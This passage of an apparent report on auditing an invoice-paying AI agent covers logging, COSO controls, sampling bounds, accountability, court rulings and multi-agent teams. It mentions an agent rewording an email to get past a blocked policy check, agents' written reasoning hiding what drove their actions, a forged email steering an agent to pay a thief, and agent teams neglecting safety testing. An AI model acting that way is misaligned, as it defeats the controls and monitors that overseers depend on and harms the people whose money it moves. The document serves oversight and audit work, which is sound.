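The auditor picks a payment from the bank statement, because picking from the log would miss any payment that was never logged. Someone who didn't build the agent then has a few hours to use the log to write down what prompted the payment, what the agent read, which rules applied, who approved it and where the money went. The auditor compares that account with the original email, the order and what the clerk remembers.

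It is best to include some awkward cases when checking the records, such as a payment that a helper agent took part in. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that rewrites an email after a policy check blocks it, tries again and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule.

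Suppose the company reconstructs 30 changes to suppliers' bank details to see whether a clerk phoned the supplier each time. The log shows a call in 26 cases and has no evidence either way for the other four. A report of "no violations found" would be accurate but misleading, since the clerk may have skipped up to four calls. The auditor should report those four cases separately.

Running the agent again on the same invoice can't replace a record, because a language model may do something different the second time. If the logs are missing, the company may still be able to tell which agent wrote a piece of text. In their third study, Nian and colleagues hid statistical patterns in agents' text that identified the writer to anyone with the right key. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, it attributed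 only 22% to 24% correctly, though the alternative methods reached at most 4%. The method has to be set up before the incident, and it can't show whether a payment followed the rules.

### What monitoring costs

Storage is probably the smallest cost. If each invoice leaves 2 MB of records, the company accumulates 40 GB a month, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Staff time costs more, because someone has to investigate the alerts and keep the log working whenever a connected system changes.

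Privacy is a more serious objection. A log of everything the agent reads contains suppliers' emails and whatever colleagues have written in the shared mailbox. It also records how long the clerk takes to make each decision, so the worry about workplace surveillance applies too. The log would also be valuable to a thief because it combines information that used to be scattered across four systems. The company should limit who can read the log, record who does, and decide in advance how long to keep it.

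Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, removing sensitive details and storing fingerprints instead of full text, but they acknowledge they haven't shown which of these methods would leave enough evidence for an audit. A hash chain can make deletion awkward, because removing an old email from the log breaks every later link. The company can instead store the email elsewhere and put only its fingerprint in the chain. It can then delete the email without breaking the chain, but an auditor can no longer read what the agent read.

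An agent's written reasoning may also be unreliable evidence. Many agents write out what they are doing and why, and monitors can catch problems by reading this text, but it may omit what actually led to an action. Training can make the text less reliable, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks acceptable may learn to write acceptable reasons without behaving any better.

An auditor can still use the agent's written reasoning as a lead, as long as other records confirm it. If the agent wrote that it had checked the delivery record before paying, the purchasing system's log should contain that lookup. If the lookup isn't there, the auditor should rely on the log rather than the agent's account.

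## How an internal audit of an agent is carried out

An internal audit combines the tests of access, approval and monitoring to reach a conclusion that the board can use. The auditor needs criteria to reach that conclusion, and the most specific ones are in the company's payment policy. The policy can leave out something important, so auditors also use published frameworks to check whether management has written down enough.

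### COSO's guidance on generative AI

For an agent that pays invoices, the obvious framework is COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI*, released on 23 February 2026, because many companies already use the 2013 COSO framework it is based on. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* describes the 2013 framework as the most common one for evaluating controls over financial reporting. The new guidance applies that framework's five components and 17 principles to generative AI, in which COSO includes agents.

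| Component | Principles | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | 1. Integrity and ethical values; 2. Board oversight; 3. Structure, authority and responsibility; 4. Competence; 5. Accountability | A named owner has the authority to change the agent |
| Risk assessment | 6. Suitable objectives; 7. Risk analysis; 8. Fraud risk; 9. Significant change | The company reassesses the risks before it switches models |
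| Control activities | 10. Choice of controls; 11. General controls over technology; 12. Policies and procedures | Every change to the agent's instructions needs approval and leaves a record |
| Information and communication | 13. Relevant, good-quality information; 14. Internal communication; 15. External communication | Clerks learn which kinds of invoice the agent handles badly |
| Monitoring activities | 16. Ongoing or separate evaluations; 17. Evaluation and reporting of deficiencies | Someone checks a sample of matches every month and reports the errors |

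Most of this would suit any software, but some of the advice is specific to generative AI. Under principle 6, COSO advises companies to ask first whether they need generative AI, since simpler automation is sometimes more reliable. The invoice agent's owner could apply this to single steps, such as finding two invoices with the same number, which doesn't require a language model. Under principle 11, the company should control the model and its instructions like any other IT configuration. Where the stakes are high, it should keep a "bill of materials" so that an investigator can see which model version, settings and add-ons were in use.

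COSO also sorts uses of AI into eight types by what the system does, because product names change too quickly to be a useful guide.

| Capability type | What the invoice agent might do |
|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Read the amount and bank details on an emailed invoice |
| Data transformation and integration | Put suppliers' different date and currency formats into one |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Match invoices to orders |
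| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Take an invoice from email to payment, or send it to a clerk |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Estimate next month's payments |
| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Look for duplicate suppliers |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarisation | Summarise a supplier's contract |
| Human–AI collaboration | Answer a clerk's questions |

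The invented company's agent does at least the first four. An auditor who classified it only as orchestration would skip the controls COSO suggests for extraction, such as human review whenever the system has low confidence in a figure.

Orchestration is the type closest to what most people mean by an agent. COSO's main concerns are that the AI will send work along a route that breaks segregation of duties, misapply a policy, or follow routing rules that somebody changed without approval. The minimum controls start with a steward for each AI-driven process and a rule about which changes need approval. The company should test unusual cases, simulate any change before it goes live, and have more than one person approve it. Users should be able to see why the system sent an item where it did, be told when the logic changes, and have a way to raise disputes. The company should also audit where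 items actually went and study how often people overrode the system or escalated a case.

COSO suggests three metrics for orchestration: the share of automatically approved transactions that stayed within the rules, the rates of override and escalation, and the number of segregation-of-duties conflicts. It sets no thresholds. If the invoice agent approved all 20,000 invoices itself and 99.8% stayed within the rules, 40 payments a month would break the rules. Some rules matter more than others, so management has to set the threshold and say which rules it covers.

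The orchestration controls also leave gaps. They seem to be written for software that directs work between people, and COSO's example is a system that sent an audit file to a junior employee by mistake. They don't cover stopping the agent in an emergency or malicious instructions in its inbox, so a company that applied every one of them could still lose money to a forged email. COSO does deal with prompt injection elsewhere in the guidance. It calls its examples illustrative, and Deloitte warns against treating the guidance as a prescriptive rulebook.

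### Other sources of criteria

Auditors may also encounter the IIA's AI Auditing Framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, Singapore's framework for agentic AI, the AIUC-1 standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and American bank regulators' guidance on model risk. Weaver's *AI Is Here* explains that the IIA built its framework around the three lines model. KPMG and IIA Singapore's *The Agentic Opportunity*, a guide for business leaders and auditors, recommends ISO/IEC 42001 and the Singapore framework.

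| Text | Status | What it asks for | Does it cover agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIA AI Auditing Framework | Guidance, updated in 2023 | Defined duties for governing bodies, management and internal audit | Only as AI in general |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standard from 2023, open to certification | A management system for AI, with policies, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and continual improvement | Only as AI in general |
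| Singapore's framework | Voluntary guidance from 2026 | Limits on risk set in advance, human accountability, technical controls and informed users | Yes, specifically |
| AIUC-1 | Industry standard from 2025, open to certification | Controls on data, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society, with tests of the agent | Yes, specifically |
| US model-risk guidance | Revised in 2026, replacing a 2011 text | Validation, monitoring and governance of quantitative models | No, the revision excludes generative and agentic AI |

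An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that a company has an orderly way of managing AI, but the company could still run its invoice agent from the account of a supervisor who has left. An AIUC-1 certificate gives more information about the agent, but one held by the agent's vendor won't cover the permissions the customer has granted. A bank can also use methods from the model-risk guidance on agents, such as comparing a model's output with what later happened, though the guidance doesn't require it to.

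None of these texts sets an acceptable error rate for matching invoices, so management has to do that.

### Planning the audit

The auditor first sets the scope. For the invoice agent, this might run from the arrival of a supplier's email to the bank's confirmation of payment, between 1 April and 30 September. A scope of "the AI" would be too narrow, because the auditor might study the model closely and never look at the payment cap or the clerk's phone calls, which probably prevent more losses.

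KPMG and IIA Singapore want auditors involved while a company is still designing an AI system. Early involvement helps because auditors can't examine an agent's past instructions if nobody logged them. Deloitte similarly advises management to agree early with internal and external auditors on what evidence will be sufficient. To stay independent, auditors should comment on the design but leave the decisions to management.

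The auditor next turns to the inventory. COSO's example entry, for invoice extraction, lists the owner, objective, data sources, model, deployment type and importance. For an agent, the auditor would add its tools, its accounts and the date of every change. The searches used in an access review help to find agents missing from the inventory. If the dates show that the company moved to a new model on 1 July, the audit period covers two different agents, each of which handled about 60,000 invoices.

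In the risk assessment, the auditor works out what could go wrong. COSO suggests considering the effect of an error, how quickly the harm could spread and how hard it would be to detect. A payment to a thief, for example, rates as high-risk on all three. The auditor then identifies the controls that address the serious risks and tests those first.

### Tests of design

KPMG and IIA Singapore advise auditors to start with a test of design, and to check whether the company has any AI governance before they evaluate technical accuracy. This order saves auditors from taking a large sample of a control that couldn't succeed even if it worked as described.

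For the invoice agent, the auditor can follow one invoice from start to finish and ask at each step what would catch a mistake. If the duplicate check compares only invoice numbers, a supplier who resends an invoice under a new number will be paid twice. The auditor can report this flaw without testing any payments.

The auditor should also compare the agent's instructions with the payment policy. If the policy allows a difference of up to 2% between invoice and order, but the instructions tell the agent to accept "small differences", the agent has to guess the limit. Even if it usually guesses correctly, the design is weak because a new model could guess differently.

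### What an auditor can test once

How many tests of operation an auditor needs depends on whether the control is a fixed rule.

The payment system applies the $5,000 payment cap the same way every time, so the auditor needs to test each condition only once: a payment of $5,000, a payment of $5,001, a payment in euros worth more than $5,000, and any others the rule should cover.

That result covers the whole audit period only if nobody changed the cap in that time, so the auditor also examines who can change the cap and the history of changes to it. The PCAOB lets external auditors carry forward a result from an earlier year, which it calls benchmarking. They can do this only if they have evidence that the automated control hasn't changed, and if the controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective.

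The agent's matching decisions don't allow this shortcut, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Switching off the randomness, where the developer allows it, wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody can read a language model and see how it will treat the next invoice, the way an auditor can read the payment rule and see how it will treat every amount. This unpredictability is new for many auditors. Stefan Lundborg, a former head of internal audit at Örebro University in Sweden, told the IIA that auditors used to set static rules for their tools and get predictable output.

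Some controls combine a fixed rule with a model's output. COSO gives the example of an agent that posts a transaction automatically only if its confidence in a match exceeds a set threshold. The auditor can test the threshold rule once, but needs a sample of matches to check whether those above the threshold are more reliable, because the confidence figure comes from the model.

The amount of evidence also depends on whether anybody checks the agent's work. In financial reporting, COSO uses "reliance" to mean that management depends on an AI system's output as evidence that a control works. The invented company relies on its agent if a manager approves payments after seeing only the agent's match, but not if a clerk repeats all the matches, or a sample of them, and records the result. When a company relies on an AI system, COSO expects it to document the instructions, settings and model version,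 explain how it chose its sample and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence for somebody else to check.

### How many matches to check

Suppose the auditor checks *n* of the agent's matches against the original documents and finds no errors. The agent's true error rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p* and the matches are independent, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

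(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

| Matches checked, with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

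Auditors often check only a few dozen examples of a control that people perform every day. For the invoice agent, even 60 clean matches don't rule out 1,000 errors a month, though the actual number may be far lower.

The 95% confidence level means only that if the true error rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain at least one error about 19 times in 20. A sample with no errors doesn't establish a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before the test.

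A single error in 300 invoices raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. An auditor who finds one mustn't restore the clean result by dismissing the error as a fluke and checking another invoice instead.

Checking time rises in proportion to the precision required. At five minutes per match, a sample of 300 takes 25 hours. To show that the agent errs less than once in 10,000 matches, the auditor has to check about 30,000 and find no errors, which takes 2,500 hours, or more than a year's work for one person. Sampling is therefore a poor way to show that something almost never happens. If the board wants no payments to unconfirmed bank accounts, the company should have the payment system block them, and the auditor can then test the block in an afternoon.

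### When the sample shows less than it seems to

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the auditor draws matches at random from the invoices the conclusion will cover, that every match has the same chance of being wrong, that one error doesn't make another more likely, and that the auditor recognises every error. An audit of an agent can easily violate all of these assumptions.

Averages can hide poor performance on one type of input, as they can in a benchmark. COSO describes a legal team whose AI system found contract clauses accurately in clean PDFs but did much worse on scanned faxes. If scans make up 5% of the company's invoices, a random sample of 300 will contain about 15 of them. Even if the auditor finds no errors in those 15, the upper bound on the error rate for scans is 18%. The auditor should sample scans separately, along with any other group of invoices on which the agent might make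 more errors.

After an update, the auditor has to restart the count, because earlier matches describe an agent the company no longer runs. If the auditor spreads 300 matches evenly over the six months, only 150 come from the model in use since July, and the bound for that model is 2%. New instructions or a new tool can have the same effect. Through quarterly monitoring, the legal team in COSO's example later found that a vendor's update to its text-recognition software had made the results worse, and it went back to the old version within 24 hours. A sample taken before the update could not have revealed the problem.

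Repeated cases add less evidence than new ones. Suppose the auditor runs 30 invoices ten times each and gets 300 correct matches. If the agent always treats a given invoice the same way, the auditor has really tested only 30, and the bound is about 10%. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size with this formula:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of runs per invoice, and *ρ* measures how strongly the results for one invoice agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always the same). With ten runs per invoice and a *ρ* of 0.5, the 300 matches are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, which gives a bound of 5.5%. The auditor cannot estimate *ρ* from a sample without errors, so using 300 different invoices is safer. Even then, the results may be correlated if many of the invoices come from one supplier in the same layout.

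The auditor can also be wrong. If the person checking the matches notices only 80% of the errors, the upper bound on the error rate for a clean sample of 300 rises from 1% to 1.25%. It would rise much further if the checker saw the agent's answer first and tended to agree with it.

Hostile inputs cause the most serious problem for sampling. If one invoice in 10,000 is a forgery, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of containing any. The auditor can test forgeries separately, and 300 failed attempts would put the success rate of similar forgeries below 1%. But a fraudster can look for wording that works and reuse it, so his success rate could be higher. For fraud, the auditor should therefore put more weight on what the agent's permissions would let a successful forgery do.

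KPMG and IIA Singapore call retrospective sample testing "ill-suited for the speed and volatility of agentic workflows" and prefer frequent monitoring built into the system. Deloitte also sees a shift from assurance at one point in time to continuous monitoring. A sample from the spring is weak evidence about a model installed in July, whereas a monitor can examine every invoice. But the monitor may confirm that an order number exists and still miss that the agent misread the delivery record.

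A second AI model could check every match, and COSO's recommended methods include comparisons between independent models. But two models may misread the same blurred scan in the same way, and the comparison would miss the mistake because their answers agree. Someone still has to compare a sample with the original documents to find out how good the monitor is. The company could do this with a few dozen invoices a week, and the auditor could then review that work.

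### Findings, rating and follow-up

Suppose the auditor takes two samples from the invoices the new model has handled. The first contains 300 of the roughly 19,000 routine invoices a month, and the auditor finds no errors. The second contains 300 of the 1,000 invoices a month that have a missing order or an amount that doesn't match, and the auditor finds six errors. In each case the supplier had delivered part of an order and invoiced for all of it, and the agent approved the full amount.

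The error rate in the second sample is 2%, which suggests about 20 errors a month, with an upper bound of about 39. The sample with no errors is still consistent with up to 190 errors a month, because it represents many more invoices. If the auditor reported only the six errors, the board would focus on the smaller of the two uncertainties.

The payment cap worked in every test, but the auditor also checks its history and finds that a developer raised it to $50,000 for two hours on 12 August to clear an urgent payment, then put it back.

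A finding usually sets out the criterion, what the auditor found, the cause, the possible consequence and the action management has agreed to take. In the finding on the cap, the criterion is that the head of finance must approve any change. The cause is that the developer's account can edit the payment settings. The possible consequence is that the agent, at 50 payments an hour, could have paid out up to $5 million in those two hours if no other limit applied, although it made no wrong payments.

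COSO wants companies to look for causes that ordinary audits may not consider, such as poorly written instructions, a vendor's update or a change of model that bypassed the usual approval. The agent's instructions, for example, never mention part deliveries. If the finding blamed "AI error" instead, management would not know what to fix.

The auditors then rate the severity of each finding. If the average overpayment is $300, the part deliveries cost about $6,000 a month, and the company can ask its suppliers for the money back. The unapproved change to the cap has cost nothing, but it should still get the higher rating because severity depends on what could reasonably have happened, and the developer could do it again.

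An overall rating such as "satisfactory" is harder to justify for an agent than for fixed software. COSO expects organisations to move from a single pass or fail towards a set of tolerances, for example for accuracy, data leakage and the pace of model changes. The invented company might accept errors in 0.5% of matches but no unapproved changes to payment limits. The auditor can then report which tolerances the agent met, for which model version and over which dates, so that directors know when the conclusion no longer applies.

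In the follow-up, the auditor tests whether the agreed actions worked rather than accepting management's word that they are complete. The choice of remedy affects how much testing this takes. If the company rewrites the agent's instructions to explain part deliveries, it may change how the agent treats other invoices, so the clean sample of 300 provides little evidence about how the agent now behaves. If the company instead adds a fixed rule to the payment system that blocks any invoice for more goods than the warehouse received, the agent stays the same. The auditor then only has to test the rule with a handful of cases and check that the warehouse's records are accurate.

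COSO recommends a log that records each problem, its cause, the repair and the retest results. The date of the next full audit should depend on changes to the agent as well as the calendar.

### How many audit functions check AI

Surveys suggest that most internal audit functions now plan to assess AI. *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026) reports that 77% include AI assessments in their audit plans. The 90% in the title is the share that use AI in their own work, and Gartner (2026) found a similar 93% in a webinar poll of audit leaders. Using AI for tasks such as drafting reports is separate from auditing an agent.

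Audit teams that intend to assess AI may not be able to do it well. In Optro's *Focus on the Future 2026*, a survey of 213 internal audit leaders (AuditBoard, 2025), only 28% were confident that their teams could audit AI risks effectively. It also found that 63% of organisations had no formal risk appetite or governance framework for AI, so their auditors would have few criteria to work with. Optro, formerly AuditBoard, sells software to auditors and benefits if they feel unprepared.

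Klokner (2026) reports in *AI in the Audit Room* that most organisations that use AI have a policy for it, but far fewer test that policy. In *From blueprint to reality*, a survey that the research firm Panterra Group conducted for AuditBoard, only 25% of organisations said they had fully implemented an AI governance programme. The survey covered more than 400 risk, compliance and audit professionals in four countries, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network.

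An interviewee in AI Magazine (2026) cited a survey by their own company that seems to conflict with Klokner's report. In it, 79% of organisations said they audit or test AI models, while only 70% had rules for governing AI. Both findings could be right, because a developer who tries a model on a few examples has tested it, but hasn't tested whether staff follow the policy. The survey also implies that some organisations test models without any rules to test them against.

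Auditors may advise more than they test. In a survey by the IIA's research foundation and AuditBoard, 51% of audit functions advised management on AI-related governance or policy, while 38% tested or strengthened measures to prevent and detect fraud. The survey covered fraud committed with the help of AI, so it is only indirect evidence about audits of a company's own agents.

Internal audits do find AI errors, though sometimes late. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reports a survey by Workiva, which sells financial reporting software. In the survey, 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in AI output in an annual report even without human review, but 26% said internal audits had detected AI errors that had already reached the board or people outside the company. Corporate Compliance Insights' *26% of Execs Say Audit Has Caught Public-Facing AI Mistake* (2026)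 reports that the survey had more than 2,200 respondents. The 26% figure excludes undetected errors and doesn't show how many errors auditors caught in time.

Grant Thornton, an accounting firm with a commercial interest in helping companies prepare for audits, surveyed nearly 1,000 senior American business leaders in early 2026. Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* reports that 78% lacked full confidence that their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. However, a sensible manager might not claim full confidence about any audit.

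None of these figures separates agents from other kinds of AI, so the share of audit functions that have tested an agent with access to payments could be far below 77%. Audit effort on digital disruption is growing. The IIA's global *Risk in Focus* study for 2026 reports that the share of audit leaders who named digital disruption among their five largest areas of work rose by seven percentage points. The study had more than 4,000 participants in 131 countries, according to the IIA's *New Report Reveals Geopolitical Uncertainty and Digital Disruption Risks on The Rise* (2025). Yet in Chartered IIA's *Risk in Focus 2027*, respondents rated digital disruption and AI as severe risks but gave them relatively little audit effort.

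## Accountability: who answers for what an agent does

An audit finding has no effect until someone acts on it. After the auditor reports that a developer can raise the invoice agent's payment cap, someone has to remove that right. If the developer still has it six months later, someone, possibly a different person, has to explain why to the audit committee.

Responsibility, accountability and liability are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. Whoever is responsible for a task has to do it. Whoever is accountable for it has to explain the outcome, and faces consequences inside the organisation for neglecting it. Liability is an obligation that the law can enforce, such as paying compensation. At the invented company, a clerk is responsible for phoning suppliers to confirm new bank details. The head of accounts payable is accountable if a fraud succeeds because the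 clerks have stopped phoning. The company is liable to the supplier for the invoices it still hasn't paid.

An agent can cause a loss, for example by sending money that would otherwise have stayed in the bank, but nobody can hold the agent to account. It has no salary or career to lose, and Reid and colleagues point out that deterrents such as dismissal and liability don't apply to agents. They therefore want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions, for the business process it carries out and for the guardrails that constrain it.

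### What a named owner needs

Kurtz and Krawiecka assert, without giving a figure, that most organisations can't say who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm. Recording a name in a register is a start, but it may mean little. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, teams that have to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough.

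The owner needs the authority to change the agent's instructions, reduce its permissions and stop it without first persuading the project's sponsor. An auditor can check this by having the owner switch off the agent in a drill. If the owner has to email a developer and wait, the developer has more control over the agent than the owner.

The owner also needs information, including error rates, alerts, changes to permissions and notice of new model versions. The auditor can test this well in a short interview by asking the owner which model the agent uses, what its payment limit is and what went wrong last month. An owner who didn't know that a developer had raised the limit in August had no chance to object.

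Finally, neglect must have consequences for the agent's owner, perhaps in their performance review or pay. These should depend on what the owner did or ignored rather than on whether money was lost, since an owner who acted on every alert may still suffer a loss. Leaving alerts unread for a month is neglect even if no money goes missing.

Ownership can also lapse without anyone noticing. When an owner leaves, the company should appoint a successor the same day or switch the agent off. Reid and colleagues describe other ways a company can identify the agent at fault but not the person responsible. The agent may use a shared account, serve several people without recording who asked for what, or have an identity that the company never linked to anyone. An investigator would trace the invoice agent, which runs under a supervisor's account, to someone who left the company in the spring.

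### Who answers for a wrong payment

Suppose that, before the company corrected those permissions, a forged email got the agent to change a packaging supplier's bank details. Over the next month the agent paid ten invoices of $4,800 each into the thief's account, $48,000 in all, until the real supplier complained. Five parties had some part in the loss.

| Party | Its part in the loss | What an investigator should ask |
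|---|---|---|
| Employee who set the task | Told the agent to clear the backlog by Friday | Did the employee bypass a procedure? |
| Owner | Kept the agent running with the right to edit bank details | Did the owner know of the right, and could the owner have removed it? |
| Team that granted access | Gave the agent the supervisor's account | Did the team compare the account's rights with the task? |
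| Software vendor | Supplied the agent and its recommended settings | Did the product work as the vendor had described? |
| Model developer | Trained the model that followed the forged email | Had the developer overstated the model's resistance to such emails? |

Several of these parties could have prevented the loss, so asking who caused it does little to settle who is accountable. The employee set an ordinary task and has little to explain. The IT team answers for granting a supervisor's rights to a program that needed far fewer. The owner answers for the whole process, including the decision to rely on access that nobody had reviewed, and can't pass that responsibility to IT. The vendor and the developer don't report to anyone at the company, so the company can hold them to account only through contracts and the law.

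Each party's share of responsibility would change with the facts. The vendor would be much more responsible if it had installed a new model without notice and the old one had resisted the same email in testing. But "the AI did it" is never a complete answer. In Amazon's dispute with the press over Kiro, one side stressed the agent's decision and the other stressed the access settings, but people at Amazon were answerable for both.

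### What courts have decided

The best-known ruling concerns a chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked it about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

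In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, took the airline's defence to mean that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page. It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

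The ruling doesn't make a company liable for everything its AI writes. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal had to find that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. An airline with records of careful testing might have had a better defence. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never submitted them to the tribunal. The case also differs from that of the invoice agent, which moves money, because the chatbot only gave information.

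Later rulings have also held organisations liable for what their AI systems tell people. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes how the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, held a medical practice liable for its chatbot's misleading claims and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. Another German ruling held Google liable for errors in its AI-written search summaries. In a comment on the Google ruling, quoted in Willison's *AI and Liability* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. Otherwise companies could escape liability for mistakes by replacing human writers, lawyers or doctors with AI, which would reward them for choosing the less careful option.

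The most prominent ruling on an agent that acts for its user is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can enter a user's password-protected Amazon account and buy things at the user's direction. Amazon alleged that the assistant did this without identifying itself as an AI agent, and sued under an American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) recounts that a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March. A federal appeals court vacated it on 4 August. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the appeals court held that Perplexity itself doesn't "access" Amazon's computers through the agent. The EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in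 the case, says the court reasoned that users operate the tool.

Under that reasoning, the user is the one who gains access, so a company whose agent logs in to a supplier's portal may have to answer for that access itself. But the court interpreted only one statute. Bristows' *Agentic AI* notes that the court left open whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the assistant's actions in other contexts.

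In England, a panel of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos has tried to answer who is liable when AI causes harm, before such cases reach the courts. Its statement, Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, covers unintended harm. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* explains that the statement starts from the principle that an AI system has no legal personality, so liability has to fall on a company, employer, professional or other legal person. Courts aren't bound by the statement and may disagree with it.

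Its treatment of developers matters most for the invoice agent. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for unforeseeable harm downstream. But Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own. This offers little reassurance to a company that has switched off every approval. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* notes that contributory negligence is a partial defence, so a developer could argue that the company was partly responsible for the $48,000 loss because it gave the agent a supervisor's account.

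### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act tells providers how to design high-risk systems. Article 26 covers the organisations that use them, which the Act calls deployers. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions, and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
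- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities if it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
- report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise
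- tell workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace, and tell people when it makes, or helps to make, certain decisions about them

Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

According to an online edition of *Article 26*, these duties, like those in Article 14, start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

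The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, but its owner could still use the list as a checklist, although it has gaps. Article 26 puts its duties on the organisation and doesn't require one accountable owner, so a company could assign oversight to six competent people without making any of them responsible for explaining a failure. Six months of logs may also not be enough for an annual audit.

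### How vendor contracts shift the loss

A court may decide that the company owes its supplier $48,000. Whether the company can recover any of that from the vendor depends largely on their contract. *AI agent liability*, by the Australian firm Astris Law, explains that a vendor's terms usually put the risk of the agent's outputs on the customer. Those terms bind only the customer and the vendor, so the company can't use them against a supplier or a regulator. Bristows also warns that customers may have very little recourse if an agent goes wrong.

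Even when the vendor accepts fault, the contract may limit the damages it owes. Standard contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees, according to an insurance-industry report cited in the blog post *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026). A company that pays $2,000 a month for its agent could therefore recover at most $24,000, half the loss. That amount would cover less than 5% of the $500,000 that an agent with no spending limit could pay out in two hours.

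A small customer may not be able to negotiate a higher cap. It might have more success asking for things that cost the vendor less: advance notice of model changes, access to the vendor's logs and help during an incident. The customer should then set its own payment limits assuming it will bear most of any loss.

### When several agents share the work

Companies increasingly divide work among agents, which can leave nobody checking the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

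No program could meet both goals. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for at most 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up. The single agent wrote the whole program, while in the team, a manager agent split the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. The researchers ran most set-ups about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

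Teams of agents missed more sepsis cases than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams, and with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 it was about 35 points lower. With two less capable models, the gap was five points or less. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore can't infer how a team will behave from how capable the model is, or from results on a different task.

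The main explanation seems to be diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix it when they did notice. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting for testing, noticing and attempted fixes reduced the difference to about four points, which was no longer statistically significant. This is good evidence but not proof, because runs with more testing may have differed in other ways. In the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

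Many obvious remedies did little. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap, and neither did requiring agents to refer concerns to the manager. A group chat helped only some models.

Appointing one coding agent as safety lead, with responsibility for making the finished program safe, worked better. This agent could change any file, including those written by other agents. On the sepsis task, the appointment raised the team's score by 26 points on average. Having the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work raised it by 15, and doing both raised it by 32. The combination was also the most reliable remedy in the news task, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. All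 the models came from one developer, so other companies' models may respond differently.

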